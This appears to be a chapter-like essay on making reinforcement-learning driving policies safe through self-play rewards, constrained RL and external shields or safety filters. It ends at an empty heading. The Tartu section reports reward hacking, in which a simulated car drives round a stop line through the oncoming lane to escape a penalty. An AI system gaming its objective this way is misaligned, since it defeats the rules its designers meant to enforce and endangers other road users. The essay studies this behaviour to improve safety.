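Gigaflow, a simulator built by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, trains driving agents through self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Each simulated world holds up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by the same small network, and 38,400 worlds run at once. A full training run covers a trillion steps, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

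Most of that driving is uneventful, so the algorithm discards the steps where the chosen action turned out about as well as expected, which make up about 80 per cent of the total. This leaves more of the computation for rare events. In a smaller experiment without this filter, the policy levelled off at a lower score on one of the CARLA benchmarks.

The reward that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call minimalistic has nine terms, covering goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, speed, reversing, stop lines and time. Several are shaping terms of the kind that Jaeger and colleagues avoid, so the system is better evidence for large-scale simulation than for a simple reward.

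Its main novelty is that every agent draws its own random weights for most of the reward terms at the start of each episode. The collision penalty, for example, is a random number between 0 and 3 plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second. The network receives these weights as inputs, so it learns a range of driving styles. Some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. No agent can see another's weights, so each has to cope with drivers whose intentions it doesn't know. After training, the operator can choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining the network.

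A designer who can adjust a trained policy's reward weights no longer has to guess them before training, but still has to decide which driving style is right. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest choosing the weights that make the policy best match recordings of an ideal human driver, which would reintroduce human examples after training.

The policy beat the best earlier systems on two benchmarks it had not trained for, scoring 93 on CARLA's standard test routes (the previous best was 90) and 93.8 on nuPlan (the previous best was 92.2). It had not trained for the Waymo benchmark either, and in 44,097 short scenes from Waymo's recordings it had 187 collisions, five of which the team judged to be avoidable and the policy's fault. However, Gigaflow's training maps were variants of CARLA's, so the roads in the CARLA test were not entirely new to the policy.

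In a long self-play test, agents averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, meaning any collision or departure from the road. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but under quite different conditions. All 50 agents in each test world ran the same policy with cautious weights, and the simulation included no drunk, distracted or hurried drivers. The team also removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' movements, made decisions more frequent and had each agent perceive its own vehicle as slightly larger than it was.

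Even so, the result is the best argument for this view. In the long test, a collision at 36 km/h carried a penalty of 4, and reaching a waypoint earned a reward of 1. Most waypoints in training were between 20 and 200 metres apart, so a crash cancelled no more than the reward for a few hundred metres of driving. That penalty is very lenient by the standard of the indifference point, yet the policy hardly ever crashed. A sufficiently skilled driver in this simulator can nearly always avoid a crash without giving up much progress, so almost any penalty is enough. The size of the penalty matters when caution means much slower progress, as it does when something blocks the driver's view. Gigaflow does not explicitly model blocked views.

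The designers also found a flaw in the reward that more training would not have fixed. Discounting gives a policy an incentive not to wait. With their discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, a ten-second wait at a red light reduces the value of everything after it by about 3 per cent, and a two-minute wait by about a third. If the lights stayed red for long enough, running them would become the best policy. The team therefore capped red lights in training at ten seconds, and found that the policy also waited at the longer ones in the benchmarks. The cap worked because the policy never encountered a light worth running during training, although the reward was still wrong.

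All of this happened in simulation. The agents also receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator. *Pictura* (2026) points out that hardly any on-board sensor can supply this information. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to simple camera-like images, but trains the policy with a version of DAgger instead of reinforcement learning.

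### The attempt in Tartu

A group at the University of Tartu tried to build a similar system, aiming eventually to drive a real car around Tartu. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two networks in self-play with rewards modelled on Gigaflow's. Their driving scores were about 30, compared with Gigaflow's 93 on the same CARLA routes. The last three rows of the table are infraction rates.

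| CARLA standard test routes | Gigaflow | Tartu, Transformer | Tartu, Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| Route completed (%) | 97 | 84 | 56 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Red lights run | 0.01 | 2.20 | 1.18 |
| Stop signs run | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The better of the two networks hit other vehicles no more often than Gigaflow did. It lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules, so Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of the violations to find out why.

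Of 110 red-light violations examined, about 84 per cent came from a mismatch between two definitions of the offence. In training, the car lost reward if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes, a rule the policy had not been trained on. The other 16 per cent were reward hacking. The stop line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so the car avoided the penalty by driving round the line in the oncoming lane.

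The reward had no term for stop signs, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from the far more common yield signs and the team did not want the car to stop at every yield sign. In 62 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations the team watched, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24 per cent, the car stopped to let someone pass, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

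Further tests showed that self-play had taught the cars to avoid hitting each other but had not taught them the rules of priority. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, the cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way 59 per cent of the time. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one encounter. The policy stopped for 39 per cent of people waiting at the kerb at pedestrian crossings. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it drove over the crossing in front of them 15 per cent of the time.

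This study does not refute the case for scale. Its networks had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's, and the Transformer trained on 57 years of driving and the other network on 630, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. They also trained on the map of Tartu, which Sisask and colleagues think is why the policy sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns in CARLA. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, although as far as the Tartu team can tell it modelled the lights and the penalty in much the same way, which makes it harder to blame the reward. The difference may be due to scale or to some detail that neither paper isolates. The study does show that a reward can look reasonable and teach a car to avoid collisions, yet still leave it a way to get around the law.

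The team proposes both larger models and better rewards, such as a penalty for running a red light at a junction in any lane. Some rules are harder to build into a reward because the team can't yet detect whether a car has followed them. For example, it has not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line.

The Tartu data also help to interpret Gigaflow's figure of 3 million km. Collision weights in Tartu ranged from 0 to 1, and 49 per cent of collisions involved at least one car with a weight below 0.1, although by chance such cars would appear in only about 19 per cent of pairs. The other driver's caution made little difference. Gigaflow's long test made every agent cautious, and therefore removed the drivers who cause many of the crashes.

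### Half an hour of human driving

If cars practise only with copies of themselves, they can settle on conventions that work among the copies and confuse everyone else. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, consider Gigaflow's nine reward terms a laborious and brittle way to prevent this. One of them, Eugene Vinitsky, also worked on Gigaflow. Their own reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and their system learns everything else about good driving from human data.

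They first train a small imitation policy, the anchor, on 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then train a new policy in self-play for 20 billion steps, minimising

PPO loss + λ · KL(anchor ‖ policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ from the anchor's, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The policy can depart from human habits, but only where the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. Training takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

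In tests, the policy drove among recorded human traffic. It caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes when trained without human data, and in 0.7 per cent when trained with 30 minutes of it. A leading imitation model caused collisions in 12.5 per cent of scenes when trained on the same 30 minutes, and in 1.6 per cent when trained on 52 days of driving. The human data also reduced the share of collisions with an impact above 15 mph, where serious injury becomes much more likely, from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. A standard measure of realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725, and the cars no longer rushed, taking an average of 64 steps to finish a scene instead of 38.

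Anchoring the policy to human data also raised the share of scenes in which the car left the road, from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. The policies with human data still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of 200 especially difficult scenes. Recorded drivers can't react, so the tests show that the policy fits in with what people did on one occasion, but not whether people could cope with its driving.

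*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a large model of human traffic in place of a small anchor. At each step the model estimates the probability that a human would have taken the car's action, and the logarithm of that probability is added to the car's reward. An action that half of drivers would choose lowers the reward by 0.7 before weighting, and one that only one driver in a hundred would choose lowers it by 4.6. This raised realism from 0.710 to 0.741 and reduced the average distance from recorded human paths from 12.7 to 4.1 metres. With this model, the car no longer needed a reward for reaching the goal, because the model already contained enough information about where people drive.

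Both methods specify part of the desired behaviour through the choice of human examples instead of the written reward. They suit behaviour such as following distance and pace, which ordinary driving shows constantly. Half an hour of driving is unlikely to include a crash, so the penalty for crashing still comes from the reward. Under the reward used by Cornelisse and colleagues, driving scores higher than staying parked once more than half of trips succeed.

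Some researchers oppose bringing human data back into self-play. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation ties self-play to the behaviour of the recorded drivers when it could explore beyond it. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without demonstrations. It gives each type its own dynamics, goals and rewards, so the designer has more to write.

Plus (2026), which develops software for self-driving trucks, trains with self-play but also uses a separate layer of collision checks. Its learned planner proposes several paths, and this layer checks them before the truck commits to one. The company includes the checks because, in its view, safety requires guarantees and verification no matter how much the policy has trained.

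## The view that safety should be a constraint, separate from the reward

A designer who puts safety into the reward has to decide how much progress would make up for a crash. Many people would find it easier to say how many crashes they will accept. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, explains the difference with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training. Constrained reinforcement learning instead has the designer set an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

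The indifference point shows which policies score higher than staying parked, but not which policy training will produce. The trained policy depends on how much progress the car loses by driving more carefully, which nobody knows in advance. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, argues that a designer therefore can't find the right penalty without training a policy to see what it does. The paper adds that a penalty chosen to make the final policy safe does nothing to limit harm during training.

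Penalty weights become harder to choose as the number of requirements grows. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a navigation task with separate penalties for unwanted behaviours such as entering lava. With each added requirement, a smaller share of the weight settings produced a successful policy. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found the same problem and proposed that designers specify how often each unwanted behaviour may happen.

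### Writing down the limit

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds a cost function *c* and a limit *d* to the ordinary Markov decision process. The cost is a second number at each step, for example 1 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

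where J_r is the expected return and J_c is the expected total cost. A designer can add more costs with their own limits, so collisions and red lights don't have to share a scale.

If a collision ends the drive and the cost is not discounted, J_c is the probability of a collision per drive, and d = 0.0001 permits a collision in one of every ten thousand drives. The limit rules out any policy above that rate, however much reward it earns. If the cost were discounted, J_c would no longer equal that probability, because a collision late in a drive would add almost nothing to it.

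Most methods solve the problem through its Lagrangian, which combines the reward and the constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimise L. If the policy exceeds the limit, J_c − d is positive, and the opponent can push L towards minus infinity by raising λ. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J_r. The policy that achieves the highest L against this opponent therefore has the highest reward of all the policies within the limit.

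Training approximates this contest by alternating two updates. The first holds λ fixed and improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with r − λc as the reward. (The term λd is the same for every policy, so it drops out.) The second measures the policy's cost and adjusts the fine:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here η is a step size. The fine rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

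### Two policies and a limit

Suppose a car has only two policies. Policy A is cautious, earns a reward of 6 and never collides. Policy B is faster and earns 10, but it collides in one drive out of five, so its cost is 0.2, which is above the limit of 0.1.

If the car uses B in a share p of its drives, it earns 6 + 4p on average, at an average cost of 0.2p. The cost limit is 0.1, so p can be at most one half. The best solution is therefore to toss a coin before each drive to decide whether to use B, which earns 8 on average and has an average cost of 0.1.

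With a penalty of λ per collision, A scores 6 and B scores 10 − 0.2λ, so the two are equal at λ = 20. This is the penalty that the limit implies. Raising the limit by 0.01 would let the car use B in another 5 per cent of drives and earn another 0.2 in reward, which is 20 per additional collision. The designer accepted this penalty by choosing the limit, without having to state it. If each unit of reward stands for a minute saved, the limit makes avoiding a collision worth twenty minutes, and a designer who finds that absurd should lower it.

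If the algorithm starts with λ = 2 and η = 50, it chooses B, which scores higher. B's cost is 0.1 over the limit, so λ rises by 5 each round, to 7, 12, 17 and then 22. At 22, B scores only 5.6, so the algorithm switches to A. A's cost is 0.1 below the limit, so λ falls back to 17 and the algorithm returns to B. It then keeps alternating between the two. Its average over many rounds is the correct mixture, but a developer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets either A, which is more cautious than necessary, or B, which has twice the permitted cost. Fixing λ at exactly 20 doesn't help, because A, B and every mixture of them then score the same.

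A real car could also drive at intermediate speeds, which reduces the need for a coin toss. But the example shows that a limit on average risk allows half of the passengers to travel with twice the accepted risk, because the safety of the other half brings the average down.

### Oscillation in trained policies

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe the same alternation in neural networks. Once a policy is within the limit, λ falls, the reward dominates, and the next updates push the policy back over the limit. Their remedy applies only during training. When the policy's action looks unsafe, the algorithm tries small random changes to it, picks a nearby action with a lower predicted cost, and pulls the policy towards that action. This pull has its own multiplier, which never falls, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy crosses the limit again.

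They tested trained policies on simulated robots, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. In a task where a robot visits goals among hazards, a standard Lagrangian method had an average cost of 21.3 with a standard deviation of 24.4. The new method lowered these to 12.6 and 16.7. Both averages are within the limit, but with standard deviations this large, some episodes must have exceeded 25.

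The standard method could also fail completely. In a running task with a speed limit, it had an average cost of 195 and a standard deviation of 389. Those figures would be expected if one of the five training runs produced a policy that sped almost all the time and the other four produced policies that hardly ever did. A stricter limit also didn't reliably make policies safer. With a hopping robot, another Lagrangian method had an average cost of 7 when the limit was 15, and 390 when the limit was 5.

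### Constrained Policy Optimization and Safety Gym

A Lagrangian method corrects the cost only gradually, so policies early in training may break the limit badly. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm, CPO, intended to keep every policy during training within the limit, at least approximately. At each update, CPO looks for the new policy with the largest estimated gain in reward, subject to two conditions. The new policy's estimated cost must be at most d, and its action probabilities may differ from the old policy's by at most δ, measured by the average KL divergence. CPO needs the second condition because it estimates the new policy's cost from states that the old policy visited, and the estimate becomes unreliable if the two behave very differently.

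Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one such update can go wrong:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected change in cost, in any state, from taking the new policy's action instead of the old one's. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400ε, so even if ε is only 0.01, the guarantee allows a cost of d + 14. The practical algorithm also only approximates the update in the proof. Even so, CPO enforced its constraints in the paper's experiments with simulated walking robots.

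Safety Gym tested it on harder tasks. Three kinds of robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding forbidden areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the layout changed in every episode so a policy could not memorise a safe route. The table gives averages over 18 environments, relative to PPO trained without constraints. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO.

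| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO was designed to stay near the limit at every update, but it exceeded the limit by more than half as much as a policy that ignored it. The Lagrangian methods almost met the limit but lost two-thirds or more of the return. Joshua Achiam was an author of both papers, so CPO was not tested unfairly by rivals. Ray and colleagues rank every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that keeps it. By that rule, the Lagrangian methods clearly won, but a robot that stood still in a safe place would also have beaten CPO.

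### Results in 2026

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison using a simulator that runs on graphics processors. They tested seven safety methods and plain PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs of 500 million steps each. A method counted as safe on a task if its average cost per episode was below 25. The table shows five of the eight methods. Its last column gives the number of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty on which each method had the highest reward among the safe methods.

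| Method | Safe, level 1 (%) | Safe, level 2 (%) | Safe, level 3 (%) | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 25 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| PPO, cost subtracted from reward | 88 | 38 | 25 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| P3O | 62 | 75 | 75 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 75 | 88 | 88 | 6 |

P3O raises its penalty while the policy is over the limit, and FOCOPS restricts the size of each policy change, as CPO does. The second and third rows are good evidence for the constraint view, because subtracting the cost from the reward worked about as well as an adjustable penalty on the easy tasks but usually failed on the harder ones.

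PPO-Lagrangian again traded reward for safety, though poor settings may explain some of the lost reward. In a task where the robot pushes a block, a tighter limit on the size of each PPO update raised the rewards of three methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better, especially when they come from a few training runs. With three runs per task, the number Safety Gym used, Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95 per cent confidence interval for one task typically extended 40 per cent either side of the mean.

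These tests are still a long way from driving. Tomilin and colleagues also trained four of the methods on camera images, and on five of the eight tasks none of them learned anything useful, even without a constraint. On the other three, images lowered the reward and made the limit harder to meet.

A cost of 25 per episode is also easy to measure, whereas a crash rate is hard to measure because crashes are rare. Suppose the limit is one collision in 100,000 drives and each update uses 1,000 drives. A policy that collides ten times too often still has a 90 per cent chance of completing a batch without a collision, and λ then falls. In the remaining batches, even a single collision raises λ sharply. λ moves in the right direction on average, but most of its movement is due to chance. With a constraint, the designer doesn't have to guess the size of the penalty, but the algorithm still has to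 estimate how often very rare events happen.

### Average cost, worst cases and single states

The designer also has to choose which measure of cost to limit. Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 in every drive, and another has a cost of 20 in five drives out of 100 and zero in the rest. Both average 1, so a limit on the average cost treats them alike. Ray and colleagues list several alternatives to the average.

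A chance constraint limits how often bad drives may happen. If at most 1 per cent of drives may cost 10 or more, the first policy passes and the second fails. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst share of drives, so unlike the chance constraint, it also reflects how bad those drives are. For the worst 5 per cent, CVaR is 1 for the first policy and 20 for the second.

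CVaR adds little if the cost of a drive is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Suppose one drive in a thousand ends in a collision. The worst 5 per cent of drives include all the collisions, so their average cost, the CVaR, is 0.02, twenty times the overall average. Limiting CVaR to a given value is then the same as limiting the average cost to a twentieth of that value. CVaR becomes useful when the cost measures severity, such as the speed of an impact. It also needs more data than the average, since only one drive in twenty enters the calculation.

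A state-wise constraint limits the expected cost of the policy's action in every state, so careful driving on an empty road can't make up for risks taken outside a school. This is closer to how most people think about dangerous driving. But the policy must also avoid states in which every action is dangerous, such as entering a bend too fast, and no training run can visit every possible state. Shields try to meet such a requirement by checking actions while the car drives.

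Stricter limits are also harder to meet. PPOSauté, one method in the 2026 comparison, aims to keep each episode within the limit by adding the remaining safety budget to what the policy observes. It met even the average limit in only 25 per cent of cases.

If d is zero, these distinctions largely disappear, because costs can't be negative and an average of zero means no drive has any cost. However, λ can then never fall, so every unsafe event raises the fine permanently, which may leave a policy too cautious to be useful.

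### Someone still has to write the cost

The main objection to constraints is that someone still has to write the cost function, and can make the same mistakes as when writing a reward. Ray and colleagues raise this objection themselves. In the Tartu experiments, a car drove round a stop line to avoid a penalty. If the penalty had been a cost instead, the car would have avoided that too, and λ would not have risen.

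Someone also has to choose the limit, d. Accident records are a starting point for a limit on crashes, but not for one on how often a car may squeeze into a small gap. Ray and colleagues say that safety requirements generally have a level beyond which further improvement no longer matters, and that a limit captures this. That is plausible for reactor temperature, but fewer collisions are always better. When a policy is comfortably within its limit, λ falls to zero and the training objective no longer favours further safety, even if it would barely reduce the reward.

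They reply that developers can learn a cost from human data, just as they can learn a reward. They also conjecture that separating what a robot should do from what it must not do makes the prohibitions easier to learn and reuse. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both.

### Learning a cost from safe and unsafe labels

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, test the first part of this reply. Their method, RLSF, starts with a known reward and a known limit but no cost function. The policy acts, and an evaluator watches some of the resulting trajectories in segments, marking a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. A network learns from these labels which states are unsafe, PPO-Lagrangian improves the policy using the learned cost, and the cycle repeats.

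It is difficult to work out which moment made a segment unsafe. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that each step is safe. But in a segment of 500 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of being safe, that product is below 1 per cent, and training on such small numbers is unstable. RLSF instead gives every state the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on these labels. With enough data, the classifier labels a state unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

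Unsafe states never appear in segments marked safe, so an ideal classifier identifies all of them. It may also label harmless states unsafe. If cars often leave the road at a bend, for example, the straight stretch before it will appear in many unsafe segments. The learned cost can therefore overestimate the true cost but not underestimate it, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true one. This guarantee assumes correct labels, feedback on every state and a perfectly trained classifier. Chirra and colleagues also tried raising the limit to offset the overestimate, which improved the reward but removed the guarantee.

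To reduce labelling, RLSF shows the evaluator only trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar states. It shows fewer trajectories as the policy stabilises. In one comparison, RLSF used about 1,950 trajectories and did better than other selection methods that had a budget of 2,000.

On 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF reached at least 80 per cent of the performance of the best PPO-Lagrangian run that used the true cost. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 40, its return was 24.7, compared with 26.2 for the best run, and its cost was 35.1, compared with 34.2. On the box-pushing tasks, its return was only about half that of the best run.

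The experiments also covered three simple driving scenarios: a blocked road, a lane change, and overtaking on a road with oncoming traffic. RLSF was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost and much safer than plain PPO. The comparison with plain PPO is less informative because the cost covered speeding and driving too close to other cars, while PPO's reward included neither.

A script, not a person, supplied all the labels using the true cost, and in the driving scenarios it labelled every step. Chirra and colleagues chose this because an untrained driver is so unsafe that nearly every longer segment would have been marked unsafe, leaving nothing to learn from. The blocked-road scenario used about 6,200 trajectories of 100 steps, or over 600,000 labels. A person could mark whole stretches of video at once, but that would still be a lot of work for a road with a handful of cars.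 *TraCeS* (2025) also tries to use labels for whole trajectories to work out which steps broke a constraint.

Some evidence supports the idea that costs transfer. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with a simple wheel-like robot that moves in a plane, then used it to train a four-legged robot without new labels. In the navigation task, the four-legged robot had a return of 1.20 and a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 when it trained with the true cost. The experiment changed only the robot, so it did not test the conjecture that a cost can be reused in a different task.

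### Safety labels and preferences together

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) replaces the written reward as well. Its method, PreSa, learns from recordings and from people's judgements of which of two segments does the task better and, separately, whether each segment is safe. A preferred segment can therefore be unsafe. PreSa trains the policy directly on these judgements, without first learning a reward or a cost.

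It begins with a reference policy that copies the recordings. A segment's score measures how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under the reference. Training makes preferred segments score higher than rejected ones, subject to a constraint that safe segments mostly score above the average and unsafe ones below it. A Lagrange multiplier balances the two aims.

This constraint lacks the simplicity that made the approach attractive. The designer sets how well the scores must agree with the safety labels, so a threshold of 0.95 does not mean that 95 per cent of drives will be safe. Raising the threshold does make policies more cautious. In one task, moving it from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 1.94 times the permitted level to 0.09 times, while the normalised reward fell from 0.35 to 0.19. Gong and colleagues also prove that agreement on the recordings carries over to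 new segments from the same source, but the proof does not cover the segments a policy produces when it drives by itself.

With labels from a script, PreSa's average cost was 0.51 times the limit on nine tasks in a driving simulator and 1.23 times the limit on 21 robot tasks. On the robot tasks, copying only the safe recorded trajectories gave a lower cost, 0.75 times the limit, and a higher reward. When Gong and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the safety labels, PreSa went over the limit on two of the four tasks they tested.

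They then collected human judgements for two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. Human evaluators, who did not know which method had produced each drive, rated 85 per cent of PreSa's drives as safe. A policy trained on a single preference covering both safety and performance reached 77 per cent. Safe RLHF, a method from language-model training that learns separate reward and cost models, reached 63 per cent.

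Each method was tested on only about 30 drives per task, so the eight-point lead over the single preference amounts to roughly five drives out of 60 and could easily be chance. The lead over Safe RLHF is harder to attribute to chance. Even PreSa's policy drove unsafely in about one in seven attempts.

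## The view that safety rules should be enforced outside the learned policy

Training constraints and reward penalties shape what a policy learns, but neither can block an unsafe action, such as driving through a red light, if the trained network selects it. Supporters of the third view therefore add a component outside the policy that checks each action or planned path before the car carries it out.

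### The case for a separate check

A driving network has millions of parameters, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as stopping at a red light. Engineers can test the network in the situations they think of, but they can't tell from its parameters what it will do in others. Test driving isn't enough either. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, estimated that confirming a rate of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Developers would have to repeat the test after every change to the software.

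Planning a path through a busy junction is hard, but checking whether that path crosses a red stop line or passes too close to a pedestrian takes only a few lines of geometry. Engineers can inspect the checker, prove properties of it, and change a rule without retraining the policy. Faults in the reward also matter less. Even if the policy has learned to treat a crash as no worse than losing a few hundred metres of progress, the checker will reject any path that it predicts will lead to one.

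Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, made a practical argument for this view in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said that even the best AI models hallucinate, and a car can't reload and try again. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, in which neural networks turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Thirumalai said Waymo had found that such systems alone could not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would also protect its lead over these rivals.

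### Shields built from temporal logic

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to construct a shield automatically from a rule that the designer writes in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. One of their examples is a water tank that must never overflow or run dry, with a valve that has to stay in each position for at least three steps.

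An algorithm turns the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whether the rule still holds. The designer also supplies a coarse model of the environment, which lists what could happen after each action but needs no probabilities. The algorithm then combines the two into a game in which the controller chooses an action and the environment responds with the worst outcome the model allows. It starts with the set of states that already break the rule and adds every state from which each available action could lead into that set. It repeats this step until it finds no more states to add. From any remaining state, the controller can stay safe indefinitely, and the shield allows only actions that keep it among those states.

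Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, an open valve adds up to 2 litres a second, each step lasts a second, and the valve has to stay open for three seconds once opened. Opening it at 95 litres can't cause an overflow in the first second, but the tank could contain 101 litres by the end of the third. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 94 litres. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow the valve to open at 95 litres, leaving no safe action afterwards.

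A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the action the policy chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the designer must decide what reward the policy gets when the shield replaces its action. Without a penalty, the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions because the shield always corrects them, and removing the shield after training would then be dangerous.

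The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model assumes. If the inflow can reach 3 litres a second, the tank can overflow despite the shield. The game also grows quickly with the number of road users. If each road user has a thousand combinations of position and speed, five have 10¹⁵ joint combinations. For moving vehicles, engineers therefore often prefer methods that work directly with the equations of motion.

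### Control barrier functions

One such method uses a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues explain in *Control Barrier Functions: Theory and Applications* (2019). The designer chooses a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is unsafe. Every action must then satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α·h

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action and α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts in a safe state can therefore approach the boundary but never cross it.

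Take a car travelling at speed v, at a distance d from a stationary lorry, with brakes that can slow it at a rate b. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a suitable function is the distance it would have left over:

h = d − v²/(2b)

If the car accelerates at a rate a, then ḣ = −v − va/b, and the inequality becomes

a ≤ b·(αh/v − 1)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 50 metres from the lorry and with b = 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 metres to stop, so h is 16.7 metres. With α = 0.5 per second, the acceleration can be at most −3.5 m/s², so the car must already be braking fairly hard. With α = 2 per second, it may still accelerate at up to 4 m/s². Both settings prevent the collision, but the car can brake later with α = 2. When h reaches zero, both require full braking.

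At each moment, a small optimisation finds the action closest to the policy's proposal among those that satisfy the inequality. With α = 0.5, it leaves a proposal to brake at 5 m/s² unchanged and replaces a proposal to accelerate with braking at 3.5 m/s².

Choosing h is the difficult part. If the designer used only the distance to the lorry, a car one metre away at 72 km/h would count as safe even though no brakes could stop it in time. The numbers in h also have to be right. On ice, b might be 2 instead of 6, and the car would need 100 metres to stop. A filter that still used 6 would let the car get far too close.

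### A formula for following distance

The lorry in that example did not move. In traffic, a check also needs assumptions about what other drivers might do, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in their 2017 paper, writes these down. For one car following another, it assumes that the front car may brake as hard as possible at any time. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may even be accelerating, and then brakes at a rate it can be relied on to achieve. The smallest safe gap is

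d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b_r is the braking it commits to, and b_f is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

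Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b_r = 4 and b_f = 8 m/s². The gap is then

20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres

The two-second rule would give 40 metres. If the rear car must brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls to 36.3 metres. The formula doesn't determine this braking rate, b_r. Harder braking allows shorter gaps but is unpleasant for passengers and gives the driver behind less time to react. Whoever sets b_r is therefore making a choice about risk and comfort, much as a reward designer does when setting weights.

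If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within the response time. RSS has similar rules for cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that there would be no collisions if everyone followed these rules. When others don't, the rules are meant to keep the car from ever *causing* an accident, which is a weaker aim than never being in one.

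### Ranking rules when every plan breaks one

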